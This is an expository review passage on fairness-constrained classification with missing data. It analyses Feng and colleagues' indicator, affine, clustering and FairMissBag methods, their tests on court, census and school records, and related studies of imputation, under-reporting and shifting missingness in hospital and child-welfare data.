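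The affine method should also be able to handle this dataset. If the first feature has a weight of −1, a correction of +2 when the second feature is missing turns it into +1. When only one feature has missing values, the affine formula can reproduce any pair of linear classifiers, one for complete and one for incomplete records. Feng and colleagues write in the main text that clustering "outperforms all other adaptive algorithms" here. But their discussion of the results in the appendix covers only imputation, indicators and clustering, and they don't explain why the affine method would fall behind. If it did, the cause must be how the intervention trained it, since the formula is flexible enough.

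Clustering was also easier here than it would be in practice, because Feng and colleagues removed its safeguards by setting the minimum cluster size to 1 and allowing any mix of groups. For their school data, they required each group to make up 30% to 60% of every cluster. The incomplete records here are 25% group 1 and 75% group 0, so those bounds would have ruled out the only split that solves the problem.

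### Fair clusters can be unfair together

Step 5 limits disparity within each cluster, and that does not limit it in the whole population. Suppose, in a constructed example, that the classifier for one cluster finds 90% of the ill patients in both groups, and the classifier for the other finds 50% in both groups. Each has equal true positive rates. But if 30% of group A's ill patients are in the better-served cluster and 70% of group B's, the overall rates are

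$$0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.5=0.62 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.5=0.78 .$$

The 16-point gap is the product of two 40-point differences, one in how the groups are spread over the clusters and one in how well the classifiers work. If each cluster has a gap of up to $\varepsilon$, the overall gap can be as large as $\varepsilon$ plus this product. Tight bounds on the mix of groups reduce the product by keeping the groups similarly spread over the clusters.

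In the synthetic dataset, the cluster of complete records contains 80% of group 1's positive cases and 57% of group 0's. The two clusters' classifiers are almost equally accurate, so the product of the two differences is only about half a percentage point. A hospital's classifiers are less likely to be so similar in accuracy, because the one for patients with few tests has less information to use. An analyst who uses clustering therefore has to measure equalized odds on all records together.

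### A separate model for every pattern

In the extreme case, clustering gives every missingness pattern its own classifier. Medical statisticians call these classifiers pattern sub-models. According to *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026), they converge on the best possible predictions under any missingness mechanism if each sub-model has the right form.

Muller and colleagues studied how close logistic regression comes to this. They assume that a logistic model would be correct if the data were complete, and that the features follow a normal distribution within each pattern, with averages and correlations that may differ between patterns. The best prediction for each pattern is then not exactly logistic, but they prove that a logistic curve stays within about four percentage points of it. The result covers some MNAR data.

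Their simulations used five features and training sets of 500 to 50,000 records. With MNAR data, only the pattern-by-pattern method had errors that seemed to approach the minimum as the training set grew. Mean imputation with indicators, which is close to Feng and colleagues' first method, had a misclassification rate about 2 percentage points higher at 50,000 records, and 5 points higher for two of the patterns. As Muller and colleagues remark, a pattern may correspond to a particular population, so a method can do well on average but poorly for the people in that population.

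The obvious objection is the number of models, which *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) notes doubles with every additional predictor. It adds that some patterns may have too few cases to fit a model. Muller and colleagues found the number less of a problem in practice. In 18 of their 20 real datasets, the ten most common patterns covered more than 80% of the records, and a soybean dataset with 36 features had 9 of a possible 68 billion patterns. Even so, imputation methods that predict each feature from the others were more reliable overall on these datasets.

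Small patterns are still a problem even when there are few patterns. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) describes health records with 16 patterns, the largest shared by 243 patients and the smallest by only one. A cap on equalized odds adds to the problem because the analyst then needs ill and healthy people from both groups in every pattern, which makes 64 kinds of patient here. None of these studies imposes such a cap.

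Each sub-model can be given more data by training it on everyone who has the features it needs, including people who also have others. *Prediction with Missing Data* lists this as an alternative, but this approach mixes the missingness patterns again. In the synthetic dataset, the model for incomplete records would then learn from all 2,400 records, and in two thirds of them the first feature has the opposite meaning. The clusters of Feng and colleagues are a compromise, because they pool patterns only where separate classifiers are not worthwhile.

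### FairMissBag

The linear methods rely on a zero removing a feature's effect on the prediction. In a decision tree or a neural network, a zero can still shift the prediction in either direction. For these classifiers, Feng and colleagues propose FairMissBag, a form of bagging, which trains several classifiers on random resamples of the data and combines them.

The algorithm sorts the training records into cells by group and outcome, such as ill patients in group B. From each cell it draws as many records as the cell holds, with replacement, so some records appear several times and others not at all. It combines these draws into one resample, adds indicators that mark which values are missing, and fills in those values with any imputation method. It repeats these steps separately for each resample, and Feng and colleagues used 10 or 20. A fairness intervention then trains one classifier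 per resample. For a new patient, the algorithm either picks one of the classifiers at random or averages their scores.

Drawing from each cell separately keeps small cells from shrinking by chance. In the earlier invented example, 50 of 1,500 patients were ill members of group B. An ordinary resample could easily contain 40 or 60 of them, while FairMissBag always draws 50. FairMissBag also preserves any real difference between the groups in how common the disease is. Some older resampling methods make group and outcome independent, which Feng and colleagues consider undesirable when one group needs treatment more often.

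FairMissBag preserves the missingness pattern only through its indicators. Resampling alone would lose the pattern, as a single round of imputation does. When FairMissBag beats impute-then-classify, the gain may therefore come from the indicators, from combining several classifiers, or from both.

### Random choice and averaged scores

Feng and colleagues prove that choosing a classifier at random preserves fairness. Suppose each classifier $C_j$ violates equalized odds by at most $\varepsilon$, and the algorithm picks it with probability $p_j$, whoever the patient is. Among people with true outcome $y$ in group $s$, the probability of a flag is then the weighted average $\sum_j p_j\Pr(C_j=1\mid y,s)$. The difference between two groups $s$ and $s'$ is

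$$\Bigl|\sum_j p_j\bigl[\Pr(C_j=1\mid y,s)-\Pr(C_j=1\mid y,s')\bigr]\Bigr|\ \le\ \sum_j p_j\,\varepsilon\ =\ \varepsilon .$$

It can be much smaller, since a classifier that favours one group can offset another that favours the other.

The argument extends one by Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, who also found that it fails for predictive value, the share of flagged people who really have the condition, because each classifier flags a different set of people. In a constructed case, one classifier has a predictive value of 90% in both groups and another has 50% in both. If the first flags 10 people in group A and 90 in group B, and the second does the reverse, choosing between them at random gives a predictive value of 54% in group A and 86% in group B.

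Random choice can give two identical patients different decisions, which makes averaging the scores attractive. Feng and colleagues write that "an analogous argument" justifies averaging. The argument works for the scores themselves, because averaging cannot widen a gap between the groups' average scores, but not for decisions that depend on whether the averaged score passes a cut-off.

A constructed example shows how averaging two classifiers' scores can break equalized odds even when each classifier satisfies it. In each group, both classifiers score half of the ill and half of the healthy at 0.9 and the rest at 0.1, and they flag scores above 0.6. They give high scores to the same people in group A but to opposite halves of group B. After averaging, half of group A still has 0.9, but everyone in group B has 0.5. The combined classifier therefore flags half of group A and nobody in group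 B, which violates equalized odds by 50 percentage points. With a cut-off of 0.4, it would flag everyone in group B. Choosing between the two classifiers at random would flag half of each group, as the proof guarantees. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues use a similar pair of classifiers to ask whether it is fairer to give everyone in a group an even chance than to decide in advance who benefits.

Disagreement among classifiers also affects groups differently in real data. Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, averaged the outputs of ten neural networks. On one set of face photographs, averaging made the networks 2.2 percentage points more accurate at telling whether a person was 40 or older, but also widened the gap in true positive rates between men and women by 1.7 points. In other tasks the gap narrowed, and on chest X-rays the changes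 were below one point. Schweighofer and colleagues trace the effect to differences between groups in how much the networks disagree. Their networks had no fairness constraints, so this is not a test of FairMissBag. But an analyst who uses FairMissBag with averaged scores could also try the remedy that worked for them, which was to choose cut-offs for each group after averaging.

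## Tests on court, census and school records, and use in deployed systems

Feng and colleagues tested their methods on complete tables from which they deleted values, and on a school survey that already had missing values. The results differed between the two kinds of test.

### Court and census records with deleted values

The court records come from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Feng and colleagues kept 4,206 defendants, half Black and half white, and predicted reoffending within two years from age, race, sex, prior convictions and whether the charge was a felony. The census records come from Adult, a 1994 dataset used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The researchers used 6,530 of these records and 11,996 from a larger reconstruction called IPUMS Adult, with equal numbers of high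 and low earners.

COMPAS has no missing values and Adult has very few, so Feng and colleagues deleted some at random, with probabilities they chose. For COMPAS they made three versions:

| Version | Feature with gaps | Share missing |
|---|---|---|
| MCAR | Prior convictions | 20% of everyone |
| MAR | Prior convictions | 40% of men, 10% of women |
| MNAR | Prior convictions | 40% of those who reoffended, 10% of the rest |
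| MNAR (same version) | Sex | 40% of men, 10% of women |

Feng, Calmon and Wang trained logistic regression with a fairness intervention, mainly FairProjection, on ten train-test splits. They varied the strictness of the intervention to produce fairness-accuracy curves. They present the results as graphs, without tables of accuracies, so readers have to judge the size of any improvement by eye. In some graphs, disparity is the average of the gaps in false negative and false positive rates. This is more lenient than taking the larger gap, because a classifier with gaps of 10 and 0 points scores 5 instead of 10.

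Under MCAR and MAR, missing indicators and affinely adaptive classification did about as well as impute-then-classify. This is expected because, in these versions of COMPAS, knowing which values are missing doesn't help predict reoffending once the classifier has a person's sex. Under MNAR, both methods clearly beat impute-then-classify, especially on accuracy. Feng and colleagues left clustering out of these comparisons because most runs found only one cluster.

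The MNAR version of COMPAS is an easy test for methods that use the missingness pattern, because missingness depends directly on the label. Data on prior convictions are missing for 40% of reoffenders and 10% of other defendants. If half of all defendants reoffend, someone with this gap has an 80% chance of reoffending. A rule that flagged defendants based only on this gap would be right 65% of the time. It would also satisfy equalized odds exactly, because the missingness rates are the same for every race. Missingness also helps predict the label in Adult, where information on capital gains is missing for 30% of low earners and 10% of high earners.

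Feng and colleagues say they linked the missing values to the label to simulate informative missingness. The experiment shows that the methods can use such a signal when it exists, but not how often it exists. A defendant's future crime can't cause a value to be missing from a court record, so in real data the link would have to come from something that affects both.

### A school survey with its own gaps

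The High School Longitudinal Study (HSLS) follows more than 23,000 US students from ninth to twelfth grade. Feng and colleagues used 11 features to predict ninth-grade mathematics scores. Like Jeong and colleagues, they compared under-represented minority students with white and Asian students. They left out anyone whose race or score was missing. The second caregiver's education is missing for 51.0% of under-represented minority students and 35.5% of white and Asian students.

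With real gaps, the results depended on the fairness intervention:

| Intervention | Method | Compared with impute-then-classify |
|---|---|---|
| FairProjection | Indicators, affine, clustering | All three better |
| DispMistreatment | Indicators | Marginally better |
| DispMistreatment | Affine | Most accurate, but less fair |
| Reduction, ROC, Leveraging | Indicators | Better |
| EqOdds | Indicators | No improvement |

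Clustering often left all the students in one cluster. With a minimum cluster size of 500 students, it produced 2.5 clusters on average, and with a minimum of 4,000, it produced 1.3. No run produced more than five. An average of 1.3 means that at least two thirds of those runs ended with a single cluster, in which case the method is the same as impute-then-classify with zeros.

The limits on group shares may be one reason. With only two groups, if neither can exceed 60% of a cluster, neither can fall below 40%. At the missingness rates above, the algorithm could split students by whether the second caregiver's education is missing only if under-represented minority students made up between about 47% and 51% of the sample. This range narrows as the difference in missingness between groups grows, so the limits tend to block splits on the features where missingness differs most between groups.

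Feng and colleagues tested FairMissBag with random forests and three kinds of imputation: mean, nearest-neighbor, and iterative, which repeatedly regresses each feature on the others. With Reduction, FairMissBag improved the accuracy-fairness curve for nearest-neighbor and iterative imputation. With EqOdds, it did so for mean and nearest-neighbor imputation. With FairProjection, it mostly reached higher accuracy but with more disparity. On the MNAR version of COMPAS, where the chance that a value is missing depends on the label, FairMissBag greatly improved both accuracy and fairness.

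The experiments do not fully support the abstract's claim that Feng and colleagues' algorithms "consistently achieve higher fairness and accuracy" than impute-then-classify. The algorithms did much better than impute-then-classify when the gaps were designed to be strongly informative, about equally well when the gaps were uninformative, and usually but not always better on the school survey. In discussing their results, Feng and colleagues write that no one method is best everywhere.

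### When there is no second caregiver

Some education levels in HSLS may be missing because the student has no second caregiver, and others because a caregiver's education was not recorded. Jeong and colleagues attribute the difference between the groups to single-parent families, which are more common among the under-represented minority students. For these families, imputation may fill in an education level for a caregiver who does not exist.

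Other blanks come from parents who did not answer. Jeong and colleagues report that items in the parent survey are generally missing 6 to 7 percentage points more often for under-represented minority students. If that also holds for this question, non-response accounts for less than half of the 15.5-point difference. A single missing indicator combines the two kinds of blank, although a child with one parent and a child whose parents skipped the survey may have little in common. *Still More Shades of Null* lists three meanings of an empty entry: unknown, inapplicable and intentionally withheld. An analyst who knows which meaning applies to each blank can use a separate indicator for each meaning.

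In the school data, even a correct missing-value indicator would give the classifier some information about whether a child has a single parent. A school that used the predictions to assign students to advanced classes might then turn down a child because of their family. Neither accurate predictions nor a cap on the equalized-odds gap between racial groups would rule this out.

### Missing tests in hospitals

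Feng and colleagues did not test their methods in a working system. The closest evidence comes from medicine. In *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (2023), Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues studied how the reasons for missing tests affect different groups of patients. They did not use fairness interventions, so their results concern the effect of missing-value indicators alone.

Jeanselme and colleagues simulated 101,000 people, 1,000 of whom belonged to a marginalised group in which the illness showed itself differently. They removed half the values of one of two features from some of the people, in three scenarios with different reasons for the missing values. In the first, the marginalised group had limited access to care. In the second, doctors followed guidelines based on the other feature. In the third, whether doctors measured the feature depended on the value they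 would have found.

They then imputed the missing values by regression, with and without indicators, and trained a logistic regression. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random ill person gets a higher score than a random healthy one. Indicators helped in the third scenario, but in the first they lowered the marginalised group's AUC and widened the gap between the groups.

The harm probably arose because, in the first scenario, only members of the marginalised group had missing values. A model trained mostly on the majority tends to estimate the marginalised group's risk inaccurately, and the indicator corrects the scores of only the half with missing values. Healthy people with a missing value can then rank above ill people without one.

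Jeanselme and colleagues also used MIMIC III, a set of intensive-care records, to predict whether 36,296 patients would survive the following week. Patients received about 40 of 67 possible laboratory tests on their first day. Those who soon died had more test orders (7.6 against 5.7) but fewer different tests (37 against 41), so the pattern of missing tests carries information about survival. Adding indicators for missing tests to regression-based imputation raised the overall AUC from 0.736 to 0.785.

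The effect on fairness depended on which groups they compared. Of all the methods, the one that used both indicators and group membership for imputation had the smallest AUC gap between Black and other patients, but the largest between publicly and privately insured patients. It also had a larger gap between women and men than the same method without indicators. A hospital that checked only for racial disparities would have chosen this method and missed the effect on publicly insured patients.

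The choice of imputation could reverse a disparity. Jeanselme and colleagues supposed that a hospital could give priority care to 30% of patients. The model missed high-risk Black patients more often than others when they filled in missing values with each ethnic group's own average, but less often than others when they used the average of all patients. The overall AUCs were almost identical, at 0.744 and 0.745, so they did not reveal this difference.

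### Missing values recorded as zeros

All of Feng and colleagues' methods require the user to know which values are missing, but public agencies often don't. *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) studies this problem in records where a missing value looks like a true zero, as in those of the privately insured people described earlier.

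To measure the effect, Akpinar and colleagues replaced some values with zeros in one group at a time. When they did this to prior convictions in COMPAS, the model rated fewer people in that group as high risk. The model always rates the same total number of people as high risk, so it gave that rating to more people in the group with complete records.

Standard remedies did not reliably help:

- Imputing every zero made the model select too many people from the under-reported group, because many of the zeros were real.
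- Training only on records without a zero recovered the correct weights but increased the disparity, because the model still met false zeros when making predictions.
- Dropping the feature removed real differences between people along with the errors.

Akpinar and colleagues' own remedy estimates how often values go unreported and replaces each recorded zero with the average true value among people with a recorded zero. Suppose half of a group has no convictions, the other half averages four, and a fifth of the second half is wrongly recorded as having none. Then 60% of the group has a recorded zero, and a sixth of these people really average four convictions, so the replacement value is about 0.67. The correction works for groups, but it assigns 0.67 convictions to people who have none. On COMPAS, it greatly reduced disparities with almost no loss of accuracy, although the researchers had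 generated the outcomes from a linear model that suited their method.

They also used birth records from a US county to predict whether protective services would remove a child from their family within three years. When they set the behavioural-health data of mothers without Medicaid to zero, the model selected families on Medicaid about 10% more often than before. Leaving out the behavioural-health data reversed that disparity but significantly increased the selection of Black families when the model selected less than about 7% of all families. Whether selection harms families depends on its consequences, and the programme that Akpinar and colleagues imitated, in Allegheny County, offers voluntary support.

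An agency that knows who has Medicaid could reconstruct part of the missingness pattern, but not all of it, because some privately insured people have earlier public records. It would also have to use insurance status as a feature, which Akpinar and colleagues avoided.

### When the reasons for gaps change

A classifier that uses the missingness pattern relies on missing values having the same relationship to the outcome as in the training data. Suppose a court improves its files until prior convictions are missing for 10% of defendants who reoffend and 10% of those who don't. If half of all defendants reoffend, a missing value now implies a 50% chance of reoffending, but a classifier trained on the MNAR version of COMPAS still treats it as implying an 80% chance. Jeanselme and colleagues point out that introducing a model may itself encourage people to collect better data.

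*Still More Shades of Null*, by a team from New York University and the Ukrainian Catholic University, includes such changes in a benchmark of 29,736 runs. The benchmark covers 15 ways of handling missing values, seven datasets and six types of model, without fairness interventions. When the training and test data had the same kind of missingness, most methods roughly preserved the disparity of a model trained on complete data. When the rate or mechanism of missingness changed, disparity often changed too, in no consistent direction.

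For example, one imputation method based on random forests preserved fairness on a diabetes dataset when 30% of values were missing completely at random in both training and test data, but did worse when the training rate was 10% or 50%. When the training data were missing at random (MAR) instead, it did worse at 30% than at 10% or 50%. Some of this inconsistency may be noise, since the dataset has under 1,000 records, with only about 300 for testing. The most accurate methods did hold up well when only the share of missing values in the test data rose.

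One result from the benchmark supports keeping the pattern of missing values. On the same diabetes data, a simple method filled the gaps in categorical features with a placeholder. The placeholder almost never matched the true value, yet models trained on this data performed about as well as those trained on nearly perfect imputations. A classifier may be able to predict well without the true value if its input marks the value as missing.

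Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2026), in *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques*, seem to contradict part of this. They created 50% missingness in German credit records, Adult and COMPAS, and compared deleting incomplete records with three kinds of imputation. The missingness mechanism had little effect on fairness. Deletion gave the fairest results on average, whereas it was the least effective strategy overall in the benchmark.

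The difference may come from the test data. Bhatti and colleagues tested every model on complete records, which suits a model trained only on complete records, while the benchmark's test data had gaps. Their result doesn't count against Feng and colleagues, because none of the methods they compared keeps track of which values were missing, and their test records had no missing values to make use of. On the German credit data, fairer combinations also tended to be less accurate.

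Feng and colleagues count it as an advantage that their methods can handle missingness patterns that first appear after training. The methods can produce a prediction in these cases, but it may be poor. If age was never missing in training, its missingness indicator was always 0, so the model had no data to learn the indicator's weight from. A missing age then counts as 0. Feng and colleagues scaled the features in the Adult dataset from 0 to 1, so the model would treat someone who withheld their age as one of the youngest people in the data.

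### Effects on individuals

Feng and colleagues warn that people may hide information if a blank gets them a better result than the truth. In the earlier missing-indicator example, a blank counted as a value of −1.5. If a high score is desirable, anyone with a true value below −1.5 gains by leaving the question unanswered. Mean imputation creates a similar incentive for everyone below the average. With an indicator, the incentive may shrink when the model is retrained, because the learned value of a blank falls as more people with low values hide them.

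Feng and colleagues also warn that clustering may assign a person to a classifier that is less favourable or less accurate for them than another cluster's would be. More generally, people with many missing values may face more errors and less stable decisions. They ask whether a system should decline to classify such people, and how to provide for anyone it does not classify.

Feng, Calmon and Wang also worry that the choice of imputation can arbitrarily decide someone's outcome. The patient whose missing cholesterol could be filled in as 200 or 214 might fall below a cut-off with one value and above it with the other. Feng and colleagues compare this to predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models disagree about individuals, so a person can reasonably ask why the less favourable model was used. Calmon had studied predictive multiplicity in earlier work.

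Indicators remove one source of this arbitrariness. In a linear classifier without penalties on its weights, filling every gap in a feature with 0 gives the same result as filling it with 200, because training adjusts the indicator's coefficient to compensate. The choice of imputation method still matters when the imputed values differ between people, as they do with regression imputation.

### Choosing a method

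Feng and colleagues advise analysts to try several methods and choose between them using validation data held back from training. They recommend indicators for simplicity, the affine method for possible gains in accuracy, and clustering when there is enough data to divide. Jeanselme and colleagues likewise recommend comparing imputation methods by their effects on each group, since they found that no method was consistently best.

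This requires a large validation set. If an analyst held back a fifth of the COMPAS records and half of the defendants reoffended, there would be about 210 reoffenders of each race. With a false negative rate near 50%, the gap between the races would have a standard error of about five percentage points, so small differences between methods could easily be due to chance.

Validation data from the same source as the training data have the same kinds of gaps, so analysts can't use them to test what happens when those gaps change. If data collection is likely to improve, Jeanselme and colleagues advise reporting how the fairness results vary across imputation methods, as a measure of uncertainty.
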